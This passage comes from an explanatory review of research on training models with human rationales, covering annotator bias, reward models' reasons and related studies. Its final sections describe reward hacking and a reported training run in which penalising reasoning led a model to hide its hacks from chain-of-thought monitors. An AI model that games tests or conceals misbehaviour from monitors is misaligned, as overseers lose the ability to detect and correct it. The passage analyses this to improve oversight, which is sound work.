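Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 language models on the labels alone and compared their attributions with each group's marks. For each text, they took as many of the highest-attribution words as the group marked on average. Token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On the sentiment datasets, the models matched older workers better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for white workers on SST-2. On CoS-E, the models matched all groups about equally well. Larger models were usually more accurate, but their gaps between groups were no smaller.

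The researchers conclude that the models are biased towards older and white annotators. However, much of this apparent bias could come from differences in how many words each group marked. If a person marks 30% of the words and an explanation picks 30% at random, the expected F1 is about 0.30. If both mark 35%, the expected F1 is about 0.35. Groups that mark more words therefore score higher by chance. The table shows the share of words that each group marked.

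| Group | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7% | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Black, younger | 32.5% | 25.1% | 32.9% |
| Latino, older | 31.5% | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Latino, younger | 29.8% | 27.8% | 32.2% |
| White, older | 34.7% | 29.1% | 33.3% |
| White, younger | 29.1% | 32.7% | 33.6% |

On the sentiment datasets, older workers marked more words than younger ones of the same ethnicity, again except for white workers on SST-2. On CoS-E, all the groups marked similar amounts. The average F1 of 0.29 is about what random choices would give. This doesn't rule out real differences in what the models use, but showing them would require comparing each group with chance. Rationale length is a poor explanation for the low agreement between younger black workers and the others on DynaSent, because the younger black workers marked a typical number of words there.

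### What pooled rationales favour

Jakobsen and colleagues did not train models on these rationales, but pooling them into a training target would probably favour the most common reasons, so a group that is small or marks unusual words would have little influence. Suppose eight of ten annotators justify labelling a review negative by marking "boring", and the other two mark "predictable". The average marks are 0.8 and 0.2, so an explanation loss pulls the model mainly towards "boring". A majority vote removes "predictable" from the target, and the loss then penalises the model for using it even though it is good evidence.

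An alternative is to keep every word that anyone marked. Using HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues compared this with keeping only the words that all of a post's annotators marked. They report that the broader rationales usually helped more. F1 for ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, rose by 22% with the broader rationales and by 14% with the narrower ones. But these gains were measured from different baselines, 0.50 and 0.55, even though the baseline models never saw any rationales. The final scores were about 0.61 and 0.62. The narrower rationales also ended up about level or slightly ahead for the other three models, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer either method.

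Other researchers avoid choosing a single set of words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) evaluates explanations of hate speech against both yes-or-no and graded marks. Its graded version of comprehensiveness weakens each word in proportion to the share of people who marked it, instead of deleting the word. If two of three people marked a word, the test keeps a third of that word's representation.

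*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a model that predicts each annotator's label and generates an explanation to match that person's perspective. Few datasets contain both disagreements and individual explanations, which limits this approach. It may also work least well for annotators whose views are lost when annotations are pooled. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), algorithms for predicting individual ratings did better on annotators who tended to agree with others. The study didn't cover rationales, but the same problem could easily arise when a model predicts both ratings and rationales.

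### Unequal explanations for different targets

The groups in HateXplain are the people that posts target, not the annotators who marked the posts. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) measured whether a classifier's explanations match human marks equally well for eight of these groups. This is different from measuring whether its error rates are equal across groups.

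They scored each explanation by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. Their measure of disparity is

D = max μ_g − min μ_g

where μ_g is the average score on posts about group g. With integrated gradients, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier scored 0.61 on posts about women and 0.55 on posts about white people, its best and worst groups, so D was 0.06.

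To reduce the disparity, they trained RoBERTa to do two extra things. One extra output predicts whether people marked each word. Another, the adversary, tries to identify the targeted group from the model's internal summary of the post. The adversary learns to make better guesses, while the rest of the model learns to make those guesses worse. The main part of the model therefore minimises

L_task + 0.2·L_rat − 0.5·L_adv

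where L_rat is the error in predicting the marks and L_adv is the adversary's error. Because of the minus sign, the model's loss falls when the adversary does badly. The intention is to remove information about the group from the summary, so that it cannot influence the explanations.

The paper's comparison with BERT also changes the underlying model, so comparing the versions of RoBERTa in the next table is more informative. Its last two columns give the disparity for two attribution methods.

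| Training | Accuracy | Average match with human marks | Disparity, integrated gradients | Disparity, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.8% | 0.55 | 0.058 | 0.049 |
| Labels and rationales | 75.6% | 0.58 | 0.052 | 0.043 |
| Labels and adversary | 75.9% | 0.56 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| All three | 76.3% | 0.59 | 0.030 | 0.020 |

Rationales mainly improved the average match, and the adversary produced most of the reduction in disparity. Even the small reduction from rationales is uncertain. In another set of results in the same paper, disparity was 0.061 with rationales and no adversary, higher than the 0.058 with labels alone. Talukdar and colleagues list only one random seed, so these discrepancies may be noise. The adversary's effect is more convincing because disparity fell steadily as the adversary was given more weight, from 0.061 without it to 0.024 at the highest setting.

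It is also unclear how much of the original disparity came from the classifier. If annotators marked posts about refugees less consistently, for example, even a perfect explanation would score lower on those posts. The score also depends on how much people marked, since a random ranking's score roughly equals the share of words marked. A smaller disparity means that the explanations are more equally plausible across groups, but they may still differ in faithfulness, and the marks may still be better for some groups than for others.

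### A target from physics

A scientific theory can sometimes supply the target instead of annotators. Talies and colleagues did this with their crack-tip networks. An established formula describes the stress around a crack as a sum of terms. The main term is proportional to

1/√r

where r is the distance from the tip, so stress doubles when the distance falls to a quarter. They fitted the formula to the measured surface movement of each metal sample, calculated the stress and marked the area where it was high. This avoids disagreement between annotators, and the theory gives a reason to expect the marked area to contain the needed evidence. People still have to choose where the area ends and whether its edge is sharp, a choice that strongly affected the results on unfamiliar data.

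The researchers also tried two deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image. On validation data, the average error (where 0 is perfect) was 0.67 for networks guided by the stress field, 0.70 and 0.72 for networks given the misleading targets, and 0.72 for unguided networks, so the content of the target did matter. The researchers attribute the slight advantage of the misleading targets over no guidance to avoiding the crack's path, where the measurements are noisy, but only one of the two targets gave an advantage. On the most unfamiliar data, networks given the misleading targets marked exactly one area as the crack tip in 78% and 85% of images, compared with 86% for unguided networks, so steering a network away from bad evidence was not enough without directing it to better evidence.

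Few tasks have a theory this precise. For example, no formula identifies the words that make a post hateful. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find problems where existing knowledge can provide a target without people marking examples.

### Imperfect rationales can still remove a shortcut

A rationale doesn't need to contain all the evidence to be useful. Suppose x1 and x3 are real evidence, x2 is a shortcut, and all three equal the label y in training. The model is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3, and a person has marked only x1. Penalising everything outside the rationale gives the loss

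(1 − w1 − w2 − w3)² + λ(w2² + w3²)

which is zero only at the weights (1, 0, 0). The model no longer uses the shortcut, even if nobody knew it was there. But it also ignores x3, so it cannot predict the label when x1 is missing.

If people do know about the shortcut, they can penalise x2 alone. Gradient descent from zero then ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5). When x1 is missing, the output is 0.5y, which still has the right sign. This needs much less from annotators, who only have to agree that x2 is irrelevant. They don't have to agree on all the good evidence or mark enough of it to determine the label.

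Dembinsky and colleagues warn that outlines of objects in images can be noisy, incomplete or too coarse, and that even an accurate outline may not match the evidence a network uses. For example, an outline of a shirt doesn't show whether the sleeves or the collar distinguish it from a coat. But removing everything outside the outline still removes a shortcut such as a coloured square in the corner.

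The worse error in Carton and colleagues' rationales was omitting useful words, and in Ghitu and colleagues' marks for irrelevant regions it was marking too much. Both errors excluded real evidence, so annotators should mark generously when marking what matters and sparingly when marking what the model should ignore.

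## Do the results carry over to models that write out their reasons?

The methods so far act on a model's attributions, inputs or internal features. Language models can also write out their reasons, so developers can train them on free-text rationales, the justifications people write for a label. This training has the same goal but gives developers less control over how the model reaches its answer. An explanation loss affects that process at least indirectly, because it compares human marks with a quantity calculated from the model's own prediction. Training on free-text rationales teaches the model to produce the text of a justification, but nothing in the objective requires the answer to depend on that text.

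The usual loss for one training example is

L = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(eₜ | x, y, e₁, …, eₜ₋₁)

where x is the input, y is the correct label, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the words of the human explanation. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second shrinks as the model gets better at predicting each word of the explanation from the input, the label and the words so far. One network computes both terms, so practice in explaining may change how it chooses labels. But the loss can be just as low if the two skills have nothing to do with each other.

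For example, the word "sleeping" is strongly associated with contradictions in e-SNLI's sentence pairs, so a classifier might answer "contradiction" whenever it sees that word. If the other sentence is about a boy playing football, the classifier can then write that nobody plays football while asleep. Both terms of the loss are small because the label and the explanation are correct, even though the classifier chose the label without comparing the sentences. Attributions can fail in the same way, as when top-layer attention matches the rationale while the lower layers still carry the old evidence.

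The order of writing also matters. In the formula above, the label comes first, so after training the explanation cannot influence it. If a model writes its reasons first, they can influence its answer but won't necessarily do so.

### Small models that explain their labels

A self-rationalising model outputs a justification along with its answer. In 2022, *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* tested whether training such models on human explanations makes them rely less on shortcuts. The researchers trained more than 700 models, starting from two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2. The largest had 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the language model in CHARM.

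One task was to classify e-SNLI sentence pairs, with 1,000 to 100,000 training pairs. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with 1,000 to 7,598 training questions. The models wrote the label before the explanation because earlier work had found that this order gave better results after fine-tuning. Each training example appeared twice, once with only the label and once with the label and the explanation.

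To measure reliance on shortcuts, the researchers tested the models on HANS, on a set of human-edited sentence pairs, and on two groups of difficult pairs from the ordinary test set. The first group contains pairs that a classifier got wrong when it saw only the second sentence, and the second contains pairs with words that predicted a different label in training. The table shows results for the larger BART model after training on 1,000 pairs, averaged over five runs. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that each was attached to a different pair.

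| Test | Accuracy, labels only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 84.62% | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Human-edited pairs | 71.20% | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18% | +0.44 | +0.86 |
| Second sentence not enough | 73.68% | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Misleading words | 73.82% | +2.04 | −2.51 |

The explanations helped a little, and the shuffled column shows that their content mattered. The exception was HANS, where every version did about as well as guessing.

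This was one of the favourable cases. With larger training sets, explanations made every model except the larger BART worse on some of the shortcut tests. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with explanations, whatever the size of the training set, though the larger T5 improved on another measure. Within each model family, the larger model usually gained more or lost less. On the everyday questions, explanations tended to hurt performance with the full training set, and the gains with little data were mostly no larger than the noise.

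The kind of explanation mattered too. For a question about where you would get a dog if you do not have one, an explanation can cover why "pet store" is right, or why the park, the neighbour's house and the other options are wrong. After training on 1,000 questions with labels alone, the larger BART model scored 49.0% on questions with misleading words. Adding explanations of the right answer raised this to 51.2%, while explanations of the wrong answers lowered it to 45.3% and explanations of both lowered it to 47.3%. Accuracy was still below the labels-only score when the longer explanations were cut to the length of the shorter ones, so length was probably not the cause of the drop.

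Across all the sentence-pair experiments, the effect of explanations on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with their effect on the human-edited pairs. Using only one of these tests can therefore give the wrong impression of how explanations affect a model.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Explanation-based finetuning makes models more robust to spurious cues*, which is cited in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023). This is compatible with the 2022 experiments, which also produced gains for some models and tasks. But both findings date from before models routinely reasoned at length before answering, so they are weak evidence about current models.

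### Right verdicts for poor reasons

More recent evidence comes from reward models, which score the answers of other models. Developers use these scores to train a language model, so it can pick up the reward model's shortcuts. For instance, if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with emojis, the language model learns to add emojis.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that read two answers to a request, list reasons and then decide which answer is better. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips that were at most 100 characters long and included the idea of playing a game in advance. A human expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and went over the limit. The expert also noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

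Two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The reasons from o3 matched three of the expert's four, while those from o3-mini matched none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emojis, its clear labels and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, without having checked their length.

The model in this example is right for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that recognised atheists by their message headers. Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, and nothing in the example suggests pretence.

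### Measuring agreement with human reasons

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues needed human reasons in a form that a program could compare. They sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas, including code and general conversation, in HelpSteer3, a collection of expert comparisons with written explanations. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and kept only the concrete ones. The researchers checked 93 of the results by hand and found them accurate. They used only comparisons with three to seven points.

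Each model then listed a fixed number of reasons, such as five, before giving its verdict. Another language model compared every human reason with every model reason and scored each match from 0 to 1. A program chose the pairing with the highest total score, using each reason at most once. Agreement, which the paper calls rationale consistency, is

RC = average of (total score of the best pairing ÷ number of human reasons)

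If the expert gave four reasons and the best pairing has scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the agreement is 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. Each reason can be used only once, so a model can't score well with one broad claim. For example, "B follows the instructions better" might loosely fit three of the expert's points, but it can count for only one.

The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Agreement was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3, although the two chose the human-preferred answer about equally often. The results hardly depended on which model did the matching (R² = 0.983 between two of them). Models ranked in much the same order on a second set of 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by different people (rank correlation 0.85).

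These checks show that the measurement is stable, but not that the listed reasons produced the verdict. Agreement with human reasons measures plausibility, and a model could score 1 for agreement while always choosing the answer with more emojis.

### Rewarding the reasons

Wang and colleagues next trained two reward models, based on Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each comparison, and training reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. In ordinary training, an attempt earns 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. In the new version it earns

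R = R_verdict × R_reasons

where R_verdict is the same 1 or 0, and R_reasons is higher when the model lists more of the human reasons and puts them near the top. For each listed reason that matches a human one, a program calculates the share of matches in the list up to that point. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the model lists three, of which the first and third match. The shares are 1 and 2/3, so R_reasons is 0.42. If the first two had matched instead, it would be 0.5.

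The two parts of the reward are multiplied, so a response with good reasons but the wrong verdict gets no reward. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its reasons. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to write the reasons people would write without basing its verdict on them.

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects subtle differences and resists style bias, and JudgeBench tests judgement on difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

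| Reward model | Rewarded for | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | verdict | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These gains are the strongest evidence in the study because they concern verdicts rather than explanations. They also fit the idea that training on verdicts alone taught the models shortcuts. Both versions earned nearly the same reward for their verdicts during training, and the difference appeared only on unfamiliar comparisons.

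Training with the better reward model also produced a better language model. In creative writing, that language model scored 69.1% on a standard benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only reward model. On difficult general requests, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Another possible explanation for part of the improvement is that the new reward is more detailed, whatever it measures. In ordinary training, if every attempt at a comparison reaches the right verdict, they all earn 1. No attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that comparison. With the new reward, the same attempts might earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the model can still learn from the better ones. Training with reasons that experts wrote about other comparisons would separate the two explanations, as the random-cue experiments did for visual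 question answering.

### Agreement in familiar and unfamiliar material

Agreement with human reasons changed as follows.

| Training | HelpSteer3 comparisons | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Rewarded for verdict | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Rewarding the reasons raised agreement by 12.13 percentage points on the kind of comparison used in training, but by only 1.4 points on creative writing. An increase on the first kind is expected, since the training rewarded nearly the same quantity that the test measured. The creative writing test had 207 comparisons, so the 1.4-point increase could easily be noise.

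The new reward compares more favourably with verdict-only training, which lowered agreement on creative writing by 7.1 points and ended up 8.5 points behind. Most of the new reward's benefit outside the training material came from preventing a decline. This may still be valuable, because the decline was severe. Under verdict-only training, the share of listed reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. When the reasons were rewarded too, that share fell to 0.05%.

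That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the reward directly trained the model to write concrete reasons. GPT-5 had removed vague opinions from the human reasons, so a vague reason from the model had nothing to match and received no reward. The figure doesn't show whether the model also stopped relying on superficial cues. The improvement on RM-Bench is better evidence of that than any analysis of what the model wrote.

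Another limitation is that the method needs expert explanations, which are expensive. Wang and colleagues doubt that language models can supply them yet, because even the best models agreed so little with people. But collecting explanations need not add much work when annotators already have to justify their choices, as they did for HelpSteer3.

### When training puts pressure on the reasoning

A training run at Google shows what can happen when training discourages a model from mentioning something instead of rewarding good reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning, often with another model's help, to catch bad behaviour. They look for reward hacking, among other things, which is a shortcut only in a looser sense. It means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that recognises the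 test cases and returns the expected outputs.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main findings from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning. The training put direct pressure on the reasoning, apparently because the grader could see it and gave less reward when it mentioned hacking.

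During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the words in the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned. If hacks increased by 26%, as the signs did, there would have been 126 at the end, about 46 silent and 80 mentioned. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by only a tenth. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates even the fall in mentioned hacks, perhaps because the model used fewer of the telltale words each time.

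Google also did a similar run after "thought visibility was removed", which presumably means that the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions in the other run. It is less clear that this pressure caused the increase in hacking, since reinforcement learning can encourage hacks that the grader misses.

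### Why a reward and a penalty differ

A simple example shows why penalising the words leads to silence. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its code passes the tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time and a hack always passes. The grader deducts 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions a hack. The average rewards are then

- honest attempt: 0.6
- hack, mentioned in the reasoning: 0.5
- hack, not mentioned: 1

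The penalty makes an open hack worse than an honest attempt, but a silent hack is still better than both. A larger penalty doesn't change this. Without any penalty, open and silent hacks both earn 1, so the model has no incentive to hide its hacks. Only a grader that detects hacks in the code can make the honest attempt the best choice.

The reward that Wang and colleagues used works differently, because it gives no credit for leaving a reason out. To get credit for pointing out that an advertisement is too long, a reward model has to write that it is too long, which it can do reliably only by checking the length. It can then use the result to choose the better answer with little extra effort. The model in Google's run could presumably escape the pressure by leaving words out, without learning anything new about the task.

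The other difference is how the outcome affects the reward. Human experts had already judged which answer was better, so a reward model that gave good reasons but the wrong verdict got no reward. In Google's run, a successful hack could presumably still earn the reward for solving the task, as in the example above.

But in both cases, training can make a model's explanations less candid. Rewarding human reasons doesn't penalise candour directly, but if a reward model is influenced by emojis and lists them among its reasons, that line usually earns no credit, because experts seldom give it as a reason. Training may then remove the line without removing the influence, because a verdict based on emojis gets as much reward as one based on the listed reasons whenever the emojis happen to favour the answer that people preferred. Removing a feature inside the model, as SHIFT does, avoids this particular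 problem because it changes the calculation instead of the text.

A simple test would be to add emojis to the worse of two answers and see whether the verdict changes. This would work even on a model that never mentions emojis, because the test uses only the verdict. The equivalent in Google's run was to look for signs of hacking in the solutions, which revealed the silent hacks.

Some models are also good at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist. The ability could make it easier for a model to avoid a penalty on certain words without changing its behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model hides anything.

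Developers can also put this kind of pressure on a model's reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes such incidents at Anthropic ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood Research argues that such training can lead developers to miss bad behaviour, or to take it for an honest mistake because the reasoning contains no sign of intent. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on reading the reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so the incidents may not reflect the general quality of its safety work. If developers use the model's reasoning to start training a successor, the successor may learn to leave out the same things.
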